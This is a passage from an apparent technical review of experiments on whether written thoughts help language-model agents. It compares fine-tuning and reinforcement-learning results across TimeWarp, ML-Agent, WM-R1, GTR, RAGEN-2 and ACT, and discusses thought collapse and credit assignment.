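For language models, the most detailed comparison is in *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026). Their benchmark has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. Some tasks require more than one site. The teacher, GPT-5, wrote some thinking, a plan and a memory note before each action. All three are free text between an observation and an action, so together they make up the thought. Ishmam and Marino kept 757 successful trajectories out of 768 and fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B on every combination of the three.

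They tested the resulting models on one design of each site, with 103 goals and three attempts at each:

| Text trained along with the action | Encyclopedia | News | Shop | Multi-site | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 42.4% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Thinking | 19.4% | 31.8% | 16.0% | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| Memory | 18.3% | 40.9% | 11.1% | 36.2% | 25.2% |
| Plan | 17.2% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 29.5% |
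| Thinking, memory | 22.6% | 47.0% | 22.2% | 36.2% | 30.7% |
| Thinking, plan | 25.8% | 39.4% | 18.5% | 50.7% | 32.4% |
| Memory, plan | 21.5% | 47.0% | 33.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Thinking, memory, plan | 31.2% | 47.0% | 30.9% | 49.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the full thought raises overall success by 15.2 points over training on actions alone. The part labelled thinking accounts for surprisingly little of this gain. Four pairs of rows differ only in whether thinking is present, and adding it raises overall success by 2.6 points with no other text, 5.5 with a memory note, 2.9 with a plan and 2.6 with both. The average gain is 3.4 points for thinking, compared with 4.8 for memory and 7.8 for the plan, calculated the same way.

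Each gain from thinking is small compared with the noise. With 309 attempts per model, the difference between two success rates near 25% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. This figure is optimistic because it treats three attempts at the same goal as independent and ignores variation between training runs. Still, success rates were higher with thinking in all four comparisons, which makes a small benefit more likely than none.

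The results for separate sites are noisier but more informative. Here is the change in success, in percentage points, when thinking is added to whatever other text the model already writes:

| Other text | Encyclopedia | News | Shop | Multi-site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.3 | −10.6 | −1.3 | +18.9 |
| Memory | +4.3 | +6.1 | +11.1 | 0.0 |
| Plan | +8.6 | −6.1 | −7.4 | +15.9 |
| Memory and plan | +9.7 | 0.0 | −2.4 | +1.5 |

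On multi-site tasks, thinking adds 16 to 19 points if the agent keeps no memory note, but almost nothing if it does. Thinking probably helps on these tasks mainly by recording information, because the agent's history contains all its own earlier responses but only the most recent page. Suppose the task is to find the vegetables that an encyclopedia article lists as sources of vitamin K and check which of them the shop sells. Once an action-only agent opens the shop, it can no longer see the article and has only its earlier clicks and searches to go on. An agent that wrote "the article lists kale and spinach" still has the list.

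If so, some of its value comes from a decision about memory unrelated to reasoning. An agent that keeps every earlier page in its context would need the notebook less, although it might still miss a fact among many long pages.

The drop on news, from 42.4% to 31.8%, is only seven fewer successes in 66 attempts. The effect on news changes sign depending on the other text, so it may well be due to chance. The rise on multi-site tasks, from 21.7% to 40.6%, is 13 more successes in 69 attempts.

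### Was the action-only model handicapped?

Ishmam and Marino also trained three models on trajectories from all six designs and tested them on all six. The middle two columns again compare training without and with thinking:

| Model | Before training | Actions only | Actions and thinking | All text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.4% | 18.5% | 27.4% | 37.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 28.8% | 12.6% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
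| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Adding thinking now seems to raise scores by 9 to 23 points. Averaging over six designs doesn't explain the difference from the earlier eight-way comparison, because the results also differ on the one design that both experiments share. On that design, adding thinking raised Qwen-3 4B's score from 16.5% to 32.7%, a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 2.6 in the earlier experiment. Both experiments nominally train the same model on the same kinds of text, so the gap must come from unequal training conditions or chance.

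Surprisingly, every model got worse after action-only training on successful demonstrations, and Llama ended up solving almost no tasks. Such training can work, since LM-BUTLER learned ALFWorld from actions alone with a far smaller model. Two features of the set-up may have put the action-only models at a disadvantage.

Ishmam and Marino state that they evaluated their agents with reasoning, planning and memory enabled, and their description of the token experiment makes no exception for action-only models. The standard prompt asks for thinking, a plan and a memory note before the action. These instructions would conflict with the training of a model that had learned to give only the action, unless its training data included the same prompt.

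The other is the history, which includes the teacher's earlier responses. The formula for the token experiment shortens the response the model has to produce but leaves this history unchanged. Read literally, it means that the action-only model had GPT-5's notes in its history during training but no notes in the test.

Either problem would inflate the gain from thinking. Rows in which both models write a plan or a memory note are less prone to this, because both models still produce some text. The gain in those rows was 2.6 to 5.5 points.

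The training settings may also favor the full thought. Ishmam and Marino chose three passes over the data because that worked best for models trained on all the text. Qwen-3 4B reached 38.5% with three passes, 31.4% with one, and 30.1% with five. The number of passes mattered more than whether the data included thinking, and a model trained on much shorter targets might do best with a different number.

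### A thinking model that gained nothing

Qwen-3 4B Thinking was already trained to reason at length before it answers. It had the highest starting score of the three models, but fell from 28.8% to 27.4% even when the fine-tuning data included the full thoughts. The other Qwen-3 model gained 17.3 points from the same data.

Ishmam and Marino suggest that teacher and student were mismatched, and that the model may have lost some of its own way of reasoning by imitating GPT-5's. They also mention that fine-tuning used at most 64,000 tokens of context, compared with 256,000 in the model's original training.

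In one example, the task is to find out which of two plane crashes killed more people. Before training, the model writes a long, wandering thought, finds 42 deaths in one headline and no number in the other, and incorrectly answers with the first crash without opening either article. After training, it writes a single sentence of thinking and a seven-step plan to look up both death tolls, then starts searching. The borrowed style plainly led to a better first step here, but the example was chosen to show structure and isn't evidence of the average effect.

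The results by site don't fit a general loss of reasoning either. Training raised the thinking model's score on multi-site tasks from 29.0% to 37.5% and on news from 31.1% to 37.6%. Its score fell on the encyclopedia, from 26.9% to 16.1%, and in the shop. When the same model learned from five designs instead of six, its average across all six was 31.4%, higher than before training. Changing the selection of data thus moved the score by four points, so the drop of 1.4 points is weak evidence of harm. Mismatch is still a reasonable guess for why this model gained so much less than its sibling.

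If the guess is right, self-generated trajectories have an advantage, because a model trained on its own successful attempts doesn't have to adapt to an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Training the thinking model on its own successes and comparing the result with the 27.4% would test the guess directly.

### ML-Agent: thoughts before experiments

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do machine-learning engineering. The agent starts with a working program, tells a second model how to edit it, runs the new version and looks at the score. They first fine-tuned the agent on 10,000 trajectories that GPT-4o-mini produced on nine tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on single steps.

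In the version with thoughts, the agent comments on the last result, updates a research plan, marks each new statement in the plan as guessed or confirmed, and explains what it will do next. In the other version, it gives only the action and its input. The fine-tuning data matched the format in each case, so the doubt about TimeWarp's action-only models does not apply to this comparison.

Performance here means the percentage improvement over the starting program, averaged over eight attempts. The agent with thoughts performed better on all 12 tasks. Its average improvement was 11.7%, against 5.4% without thoughts. On the nine tasks not in the training data, the averages were 9.6% with thoughts and 4.1% without.

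Two tasks account for about 60% of the total difference. The improvement rose from 13.0% to 33.8% in classifying small photographs and from 28.7% to 52.4% in cleaning up scanned documents. On five tasks the difference was less than 1.2 points. In detecting toxic comments, the agent with thoughts improved the starting program by only 0.01%, and the other agent did not improve it. Individual attempts also varied widely. On a leaf-classification task, the agent with thoughts averaged 13.9% with a standard deviation of 20.4 points, so its lead over the other agent's 2.5% could easily be due to chance.

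Liu and colleagues compared the agents only after both stages of training, so the benefit could have come from either stage. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the agent writes its own thoughts and is rewarded for what follows, so part of this comparison concerns self-generated text.

Removing the thoughts also left some of their content in the actions, because both agents have to write a detailed instruction in ordinary language to edit a program. In one published trajectory, the agent proposes in its thought to lower the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5, then repeats this as an instruction in the action. The thought adds the reason, that a smaller rate may help the program converge. The text before the thought also records that the error has fallen from 0.0884 to 0.0838 and is still far from the target. An action-only agent has to work this out again from the raw output whenever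 it needs it.

### Predicting what shoppers do

A matched comparison also exists for agents that imitate people. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) describes models that predict the next action of real customers in an online shop. The recordings contain no thoughts, so the researchers added synthesized hindsight thoughts. For the comparison, they removed these thoughts from both training and evaluation.

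Most of the models predicted actions more accurately with thoughts, and their relative gains ranged from 3.54% to 69.39%. Relative gains can look large when the starting accuracy is low. A more important limitation is that accuracy measures only whether the model matched the customer's action, not whether that action was sensible. The result shows that invented reasons can help a model predict behavior, even when nobody knows whether the customer had them.

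### Where thoughts help most and least

Thoughts helped on average in all these experiments, but the size of the gain varied a lot by task. In TimeWarp, the gain was largest on multi-site tasks, which also take many more steps than news tasks. Longer tasks give an agent more to keep track of and more chances to forget the goal. Prompted ALFWorld agents failed in these same ways when Yao and colleagues removed their thoughts. In BabyAI, Hu and Clune found the greatest benefit on unfamiliar missions, where an agent can't repeat a sequence it has learned.

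Thoughts should matter least when the current observation makes the next action clear, since action-only training can then learn the same rule directly. They also can't help much when the agent has no useful action available, as may have been the case with the toxic comments. None of the experiments varied task length or novelty while holding everything else fixed, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A designer could test it by counting how many earlier facts each task requires and checking whether the gain from thoughts rises with that number.

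### What else could produce the gain

Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show why the thoughts helped. They add training text, give the model more computation before it acts, and may carry knowledge from the teacher.

If a thought has 120 tokens and the action after it has 12, a model trained on both learns from eleven times as many tokens in the same number of steps as a model trained on the actions alone. The extra text might help regardless of what it says, for instance by keeping the model from overfitting to the actions. *VLAFlow* (2026) tested this possibility in robots that learn to generate verbal descriptions of their movements. The researchers shuffled the descriptions among the examples in each training batch, so that each movement came with the description of another. The observations, instructions, target movements and weight on the language loss stayed the same. A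 benefit that didn't depend on what the text said would survive the shuffling. The paper interprets the result as evidence that the words have to match the action. Descriptions of movements are simpler than thoughts, but the same control would work for agents that write thoughts.

There is also evidence that models can improve while learning from fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues, who compared prompt actions with CoT actions, kept the thoughts but removed some of the training signal on actions. For a random share of the examples, they trained the model to write the thought and begin an action, but not to choose a particular action. This improved performance in most combinations of environment and model, with the largest gains in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their explanation is that training on actions partly teaches the model to guess the action straight from the history, and that a weaker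 signal makes it less likely to learn this shortcut.

The second possibility is that thoughts help by giving the model extra computation during the test. Every token a model writes takes another pass through the network, and the action can draw on the results. Some of the benefit might therefore remain even if the words meant nothing. Hu and Clune's wordless control is evidence against this for their small agent, but the language-model experiments had no such control. The action-only agents acted without writing thoughts first, so they used far fewer tokens per step. They could have used the same budget to generate several candidate actions and pick the most common one. Another way to separate training from computation is to make an agent that learned from thoughts act without writing any. If it still outperforms the action-only agents, the thoughts helped during training.

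Teacher knowledge is the hardest of the three to rule out, especially in TimeWarp. Ishmam and Marino gave GPT-5 the expected answer to each training task and a plan that people had refined after using the site. GPT-5 succeeded in 98.6% of the training tasks with this help, and in 60% to 70% of tasks in a smaller trial without the human refinements. Its thoughts are forward thoughts, since it wrote each one before acting, but it had information that the student has to discover.

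The student would learn some of that knowledge from the actions, but the text conveys it more directly. A plan to open both articles and compare their dates gives the student a general method that it would otherwise have to infer from a series of clicks. The plan was also the most valuable of the three kinds of text. This result is equally consistent with two explanations: the gain came largely from passing on the human plans, or writing any plan helps an agent act.

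Self-training lacks this source of knowledge, so the 15.2 points that Qwen-3 4B gained from fine-tuning on GPT-5's full thoughts are a poor predictor of what it would gain from fine-tuning on its own.

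## Reinforcement learning with and without thoughts

The agents in TimeWarp and ML-Agent first learned from thoughts that a stronger model had written. Under reinforcement learning, an agent learns from thoughts it wrote itself. These experiments should provide the strongest evidence about self-generated thoughts, but their results also disagree the most. Removing the thoughts lowers success in some experiments and raises it in others. In a few experiments, the agent keeps writing thoughts that no longer have any connection to the situation.

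### How a thought gets credit

Let h be the history, z the thought and a the action. The *advantage* A is how much better the attempt went than comparable attempts. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the model's weights in the direction

A · ∇ log p(z, a | h) = A · ∇ log p(z | h) + A · ∇ log p(a | h, z).

The same A multiplies both terms, so if the attempt goes well, the thought becomes more probable even if it was false or had no effect on the action.

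Some of these errors cancel over many attempts. In the earlier example of the kitchen with the dirty plates, the agent thinks of cupboards 80% of the time and of the dishwasher otherwise. It opens the dishwasher with probability 0.1 after the first thought and 0.9 after the second. If opening the dishwasher earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. In 8% of attempts, the agent writes about cupboards but opens the dishwasher, so the mistaken thought gets an advantage of 0.74. In 72%, it writes about cupboards and fails, so the thought gets an advantage of −0.26. The average advantage is −0.16 for the thought about cupboards and 0.64 for the thought about the dishwasher, so training makes the better thought more likely.

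If the agent were equally likely to open the dishwasher after either thought, both thoughts would have an average advantage of zero. Chance would still make each thought more or less likely after a given batch, but the reward would not consistently favor either one. Other pressures on the text, such as a length limit or a penalty for diverging from the original model, would then determine how the thoughts changed. However, a thought stays in the history, so it could still be reinforced if it improved a later action.

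Thoughts are usually much longer than actions, so they supply most of the terms in the sum over tokens. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, trained agents that act on images, and scaled the thought part down with a weight λ:

log π = λ · log p(z | h) + log p(a | h, z).

They set λ to 0.5 in a card game and 0.2 in ALFWorld. This reduces the thought's share of each update but doesn't separate good thoughts from bad ones. The reward is even less tied to the agent's text when that text contains no valid action, because the program then executes a random legal one and the resulting reward still applies to the text.

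### Experiments in which thoughts helped

In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained a phone-operating agent on simulated screens instead of a real phone. A second, fixed model generated the screen that would follow each action. The seven-billion-parameter agent completed 39.8% of AndroidWorld tasks with chain of thought and 34.6% without it. On the harder tasks, which need at least five steps, it completed 32.7% with chain of thought and 27.8% without it.

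The comparison probably overstates how much the words contribute, because removing the thoughts appears to remove the agent's simulator previews too. The agent can call the simulator in the middle of a thought, look at the predicted screen and revise its plan. In one example, it finds that a click would miss the search bar and moves the click to the left. The agent without thoughts still scored far above the 22.4% that the same model scored before training, achieving about 70% of the improvement.

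Simulator calls fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 per attempt during training, while the average reward rose. Han and Qian interpret this as the agent learning when a preview is worthwhile. But their reward also gave successful attempts more credit for making fewer calls than their group's average, which would reduce calls even if the agent had not learned this.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from thoughts. Its main test is a multi-armed bandit, a game in which each of several buttons gives a random reward and the player has to find the best one by trial. The model was Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma2. After reinforcement learning without thoughts, it barely matched the same model only prompted to think. Reinforcement learning with thoughts did better than either.

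By contrast, when Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 32,000 games played by an expert algorithm, it played about as well as the expert whether or not the data included reasoning. An expert's choices already reflect its calculations. A model that learns from reward has to find good choices itself, and in this game it apparently needed the text to do so. The amount of text also mattered, since doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens per step brought the trained two-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained nine-billion-parameter one, while a lower limit led to poor play.

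The same study found that a model can reason correctly and still act badly, a problem called the *knowing-doing gap*. The expert algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to the average payoff of any button the player has tried only a few times, then picks the button with the highest total. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma2 model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. The calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, the model chose that button in only 21% of cases and the best of those it had already tried in 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction).

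Reinforcement learning could in principle close the gap, because following a correct calculation earns more reward than ignoring it, which strengthens the second term of the gradient. Schmied and colleagues conclude that it does narrow the gap. Their main evidence is that the trained two-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons. They do not repeat the count of ignored calculations after training.

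Rawat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gain in *When Actions Teach You to Think*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on customer-service conversations in three stages: fine-tuning without thoughts, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples with thoughts written by GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning in which the model wrote its own thoughts. They report a relative improvement of 1.5% over the first stage. The model's score for choosing correctly between calling a tool and answering directly rose from 0.891 to 0.902 in familiar domains and from 0.837 to 0.852 in an unfamiliar one. Its accuracy in naming the tool did not improve in familiar domains.

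Part of that gain made up for a loss, since the few examples with thoughts had lowered the first score to 0.875. Rawat and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning without thoughts, so the extra training could account for the whole improvement. Their reward included credit for writing a thought of 15 to 100 words, which encouraged the model to keep writing thoughts even if they were useless.

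The starting point matters too. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to raise Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on a set of web tasks from 8.5% to 44.8%, and a smaller Qwen model's from 6.1% to 33.9%. The paper usually starts from a model trained to imitate demonstrations, and it compares this with two variants. R1-Zero skips the imitation, while R1-CoT starts from a model that has learned long reasoning. The paper concludes that the initial imitation is important. This makes sense because an agent that almost never succeeds gives the algorithm few good attempts to compare with bad ones.

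### Experiments in which agents did better without thoughts

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with and without thoughts, using supervised fine-tuning and three reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and judges each one against the group's average reward. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. PPO instead trains a second network to estimate how well the attempt is going. Each cell gives success with thoughts, then without:

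| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.7% → 19.9% | 26.4% → 12.8% | 63.8% → 46.4% | 60.3% → 50.6% |
| GRPO | 72.8% → 83.6% | 60.1% → 62.8% | 77.6% → 86.8% | 66.1% → 72.9% |
| DAPO | 70.5% → 78.9% | 62.3% → 64.0% | 78.7% → 83.2% | 69.2% → 71.6% |
| PPO | 64.6% → 61.4% | 51.5% → 49.6% | 80.4% → 82.3% | 68.7% → 67.4% |

Thoughts helped every supervised model and hurt every model trained with GRPO or DAPO. The results with PPO were mixed. Zhang and Zhang don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight GRPO and DAPO results went the same way.

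Their explanation is that thinking before acting narrows exploration. They measure *action entropy*, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible actions, averaged over the action's tokens. During training in ALFWorld, entropy was generally lower after a thought than when the model chose from the same observation without one. After a thought that ends with "I need to go to the cupboard", the model is unlikely to sample a different action. An agent that always tries the action that looks best at first may never discover a better one.

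The measurement is weak evidence that thinking reduces exploration, because any thought that influences an action tends to lower the entropy of the action given that thought. In the dishwasher example, the entropy of the choice is 0.47 bits after either thought. Averaged over thoughts, the agent opens the dishwasher 26% of the time, and the entropy is 0.83 bits, because the agent varies its actions by varying its thoughts. The difference of 0.36 bits is the information that the thought carries about the action, and it would be zero only if the thoughts had no influence. Showing that thinking reduces exploration would require sampling many thoughts for the same history and comparing the resulting mixture of actions with the actions of an agent that doesn't think.

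Schmied and colleagues found the opposite effect on exploration. Given ten buttons and 50 turns, prompted Gemma2 models without thoughts tried only about 25% of the buttons. With thoughts, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. An agent that writes "I have not tried the purple button yet" and then presses it has almost no entropy at that step, but if it continues this way it will try every button. Most of the difficulty in a bandit game is keeping track of past attempts, but an agent looking for a mug in ALFWorld may find it just as well through random variation.

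Another possible explanation is how the algorithms assign credit. GRPO and DAPO, as usually applied, give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so all the tokens in a long thought receive equal credit, whether or not they contributed to the result. PPO's second network can in principle give different parts of the attempt different credit, and with PPO the thoughts did little harm. This is a conjecture, since Zhang and Zhang did not vary how the credit was distributed.

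They propose a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, the agent writes the action and then a thought to justify it, with extra randomness at the tokens that matter most for the choice. In the second, training returns to the usual order, with the thought before the action. They call this ActRe, but it is unrelated to the annotation prompt of the same name in A3T. In the first stage, the thought can't affect the action before it, yet it shares the credit if the attempt succeeds.

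In ALFWorld, the two-stage procedure raised GRPO's success from 73% to 83% with the smaller model and from 78% to 86% with the larger, but GRPO without thoughts reached 83.6% and 86.8%. On WebShop, the two-stage procedure reached 64% and 69%, against 62.8% and 72.9% for GRPO without thoughts. Judged by success on these tasks alone, the procedure mostly brings agents with thoughts to about the level of agents without them. Zhang and Zhang argue that thoughts are worth keeping because they make agents more robust and easier to interpret.

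### Thought collapse

Wei and colleagues describe a more drastic failure. In their card game, Points24, the agent sees a picture of four playing cards and must build a formula equal to 24, adding one number or symbol at a time. It loses one point for an illegal move or a wrong formula and earns ten for a correct formula. The agent may take up to 20 steps.

Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to follow the format, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for the actions only. They found that the thoughts quickly lost their variety, and they call this *thought collapse*. At two checkpoints, the agent gave the same thought, that it should append 10 to the formula, for different states of the game. Thought collapse occurred in both the seven-billion-parameter model and a larger one with 13 billion, and extending training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps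 did not fix it. It rarely occurred in simpler games that take five steps or fewer.

In one published attempt, the agent reads the same four cards as a different hand at almost every step. From the fourth step on, it keeps trying to add a 7, an 8 or a 2, and the game rejects each one. Every thought names the number that the agent then plays, so a check for consistency between thought and action would find nothing wrong.

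To prevent collapse, Wei and colleagues added a *corrector*. After each step, GPT-4o reads the thought alongside the picture and checks whether it identifies the cards, proposes a workable formula and chooses the right next symbol. It can call a short program that finds every solution for the four cards. If the thought is wrong, GPT-4o rewrites it. Training then minimizes

PPO loss on the agent's attempts − Σ log p(corrected thought | state).

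The second part is ordinary imitation learning, applied only to thoughts. It uses all the corrections so far, because training only on the newest ones made the agent forget what it had learned earlier.

| Agent | Success in Points24 |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 2.5% |
| Imitation of corrected thoughts alone | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with the solution program | 13.5% |
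| GTR: both together | 17.5% |

In ALFWorld, with pictures but no text descriptions, the corresponding figures were 6% before training, 4% with reinforcement learning alone and 17% with GTR.

GTR also rewarded valid formatting and ended hopeless attempts early, so the corrected thoughts may not explain all of its advantage over reinforcement learning alone. But their content did matter, since the agent did not improve when GPT-4o corrected thoughts without the solution program. Training the agent to imitate GPT-4o's actions as well as its thoughts also worked poorly, partly because GPT-4o sometimes approved thoughts and actions that did not match each other.

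Wei and colleagues also tried phasing out the imitation loss, hoping that the agent would first learn to reason and then explore freely. Performance stalled, and the outputs suggested that collapse was returning. So in this game, the reward could not maintain good thoughts even after a teacher had supplied them. GTR therefore produces a mixture of the agent's own reasoning and GPT-4o's, although the agent ended up playing better than GPT-4o.

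### Thoughts that stop depending on the situation

Collapse is harder to notice when the wording stays varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. The agent has many ways of saying much the same thing, and uses them in every situation. Entropy, which developers often monitor during training, can miss the problem. If X is the history and Z the thought, then

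H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z) is the total variety of thoughts. H(Z | X) is their variety within one situation, which the usual entropy measures track. I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, is how much a thought reveals about the situation that produced it. Mutual information can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

Wang and colleagues use a matching test to estimate how much a model's thoughts depend on the situation. They take a thought from one situation and calculate the probability the model would assign it there and in each of the other situations in the batch. The thought counts as a match if its probability is highest in its own situation. With 64 situations and completely generic thoughts, 1.6% would match by chance. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so it needs no outside judge. In their runs without any remedy, the match rate fell early, before success declined,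 while entropy stayed high.

They trace the problem to situations in which every attempt earns about the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so the task reward has little effect on training. The training objective still penalizes moving away from the original model and often gives a bonus for high entropy. Both terms apply equally in all situations, and the model can earn the bonus with varied wording that ignores the task. This extends the case of zero average advantage in the dishwasher example to whole attempts.

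To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They ranked the puzzles in each step by how much the reward varied between attempts and trained four agents, each on a different quarter of the ranking. From the highest quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the mutual information scores were 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73.

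Their remedy is to update the model only on the situations with the greatest variation in reward. In Sokoban, this raised the best success rate with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, the rate rose from 67.0% to 77.9%, though it fell by three points with GRPO. Results on the two mathematics tasks hardly changed. When random slipping determined most moves in FrozenLake, the advantage disappeared because differences in reward reflected luck more than reasoning.

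The link between situation-specific thoughts and success is weaker than the explanation suggests. Across runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.39 at best, though the entropy measures did worse, at −0.11 to −0.14. In one control, Wang and colleagues kept all the Sokoban puzzles but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% even as the agent's thoughts became more generic, with the mutual information score falling from 0.83 to 0.20.

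They also found that reasoning became shorter during training in all eight environments they examined, and they treat this as a sign of collapse. Shorter reasoning alone is weak evidence of collapse, because the thoughts of Rawat and colleagues' model shrank from about 80 tokens to 60 while its accuracy rose. The matching test also doesn't check whether an agent's thoughts affect its actions. An agent could pass by describing each kitchen accurately and then act without using the description.

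### When the reward can sustain a thought

These results fit the idea that the reward can keep thoughts useful when attempts from the same history turn out differently and the difference depends partly on what the agent wrote. Bandit games meet this condition, since a correct tally of past payoffs leads to better choices. A step with only one sensible action doesn't meet it, and neither does a task the agent almost always fails. Long attempts weaken the signal because the final reward also reflects every other step. This could explain why collapse appeared in Points24 and not in the shorter card games, but those games were also easier.

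Developers can also design a training task that meets the condition. In *Agentic Critical Training* (ACT), Liu and colleagues pair the expert's action at each step of a demonstration with a different one proposed by the untrained model. The agent sees both in random order, reasons in its own words and chooses one. It receives 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for another valid one, and loses 0.5 for a formatting error. Liu and colleagues omit the 0.1 reward on WebShop because the set of possible searches is open-ended. The reward arrives immediately after a single thought, and the agent can learn from it as long as it sometimes chooses wrongly. Liu and colleagues also set the penalty for straying from the original model to zero, which removes one of the pressures that Wang and colleagues blame for generic reasoning.

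Early Experience used similar pairs but trained the agent to imitate a fixed explanation of the expert's choice, whereas ACT uses no reference explanation. After ACT, the agent learns to imitate expert actions and can then be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, ACT followed by imitation scored 32.9 on ScienceWorld, compared with 22.8 for imitated reflections and 21.9 for plain imitation. Repeating the imitation stage instead of adding ACT gave 22.0, so longer training does not explain the gain.

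The most useful comparison keeps the pairs of actions and the later training the same but changes how the agent learns to choose. One alternative is DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a reward. All five versions below end with imitation and reinforcement learning. ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the rest are success rates:

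| Preparation | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 90.8% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| Supervised training on the choice | 94.8% | 92.8% | 37.7% | 30.1 |
| DPO | 93.6% | 90.1% | 41.4% | 33.6 |
| Reward for the choice, no instruction to reason | 94.5% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 28.1 |
| Reward for the choice, with reasoning (ACT) | 96.2% | 91.5% | 42.8% | 34.6 |

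ACT scored highest on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The same reward without the instruction to reason left the agent slightly worse there than no preparation at all. Scores are averages of three runs, and reasoning added 6.5 points on ScienceWorld, well beyond the variation between runs. But DPO came within 1.5 points of ACT on both benchmarks, so an agent can get much of the benefit of the pairs without a reward for reasoned choices. In ALFWorld the differences are small, and two of the alternatives scored slightly higher than ACT in new rooms. The comparison with and without the instruction to reason is still good evidence that reinforcing a model's own thoughts can improve an agent, although the model only had to compare two given actions, not come up with one.

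Liu and colleagues examined whether the trained model's choices depended on its reasoning, using 400 new pairs from ALFWorld. The model chose correctly in 86.5% of cases when it reasoned freely and in 80.75% when it had to choose immediately. The researchers also inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the inferior action. The original model followed this argument in 81.75% of cases and the trained model in 28.25%. Training with the reward had led the model to make some use of its own reasoning and to usually disregard written reasoning that pointed to the wrong action.

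## Mixed formats: how often, how long and what kind of thought

Most of the experiments so far compare an agent that writes a thought before every action with one that writes none. Many working agents fall in between. Their developers decide how often the agent thinks, what kind of thoughts it learns from, how long they are, and whether the agent can still read them at later steps. Few studies vary these choices one at a time.

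### When to write a thought

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct's sparse thoughts in ALFWorld with those of ReAct-IM, a variant modeled on Inner Monologue, an earlier method for controlling robots. ReAct-IM wrote thoughts densely, but these could describe only the state of the environment and what the agent still had to do to reach its goal. Both agents used PaLM-540B with six prompts and no further training.

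| Type of task | Sparse, free thoughts | Dense, restricted thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 65% | 55% |
| Clean it first | 39% | 59% |
| Heat it first | 83% | 60% |
| Cool it first | 76% | 55% |
| Examine it under a lamp | 55% | 23% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 24% | 24% |
| All tasks, average prompt | 57% | 48% |
| All tasks, best prompt | 71% | 53% |

The restricted thoughts did not split the goal into parts, so the agent often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal or what should come next. They also contained no everyday knowledge about where people keep things, so the agent struggled to find objects.

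ReAct-IM changed both the frequency and the content of the thoughts, so its lower scores are not evidence that agents should think less often. They are better evidence that content matters. With the best prompt for each task type, even an agent without thoughts beat ReAct-IM on four of the six types, including by 72% to 39% on examining an object under a lamp. Separating the effects of frequency and content would take two more agents, one with sparse, restricted thoughts and one with dense, free ones.

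A model can also learn the timing from its training data. If some steps in the data have thoughts and others don't, fine-tuning trains the model to predict which comes next, a thought or an action. Outcome filtering gives little guidance where the agent succeeds equally often with and without a thought. To teach an agent to skip needless thoughts, training has to charge for them. If S is the chance of success, n the length of the thought in tokens and c the cost per token, a thought is worth writing when

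S(with the thought) − S(without it) > c · n.

For example, if the penalty is 0.0005 per token, a 120-token thought has to raise the chance of success by more than six percentage points to outweigh it.

### Mixing searches, plain reasoning and reflection

ReAct and plain chain of thought tend to fail in different ways. Yao and colleagues labelled samples of failed attempts on HotpotQA by hand. Reasoning errors, including loops in which the agent repeated earlier thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Combining the methods by a fixed rule worked better than either alone. When ReAct ran out of steps, the program took the most common answer from a set of chains of thought. The combination reached 35.1% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for ReAct alone and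 33.4% for a vote among 21 chains of thought.

Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, replaced the fixed rule with training. They had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions in three ways and put the successful attempts into the ReAct format:

- 500 ordinary ReAct trajectories, with searches.
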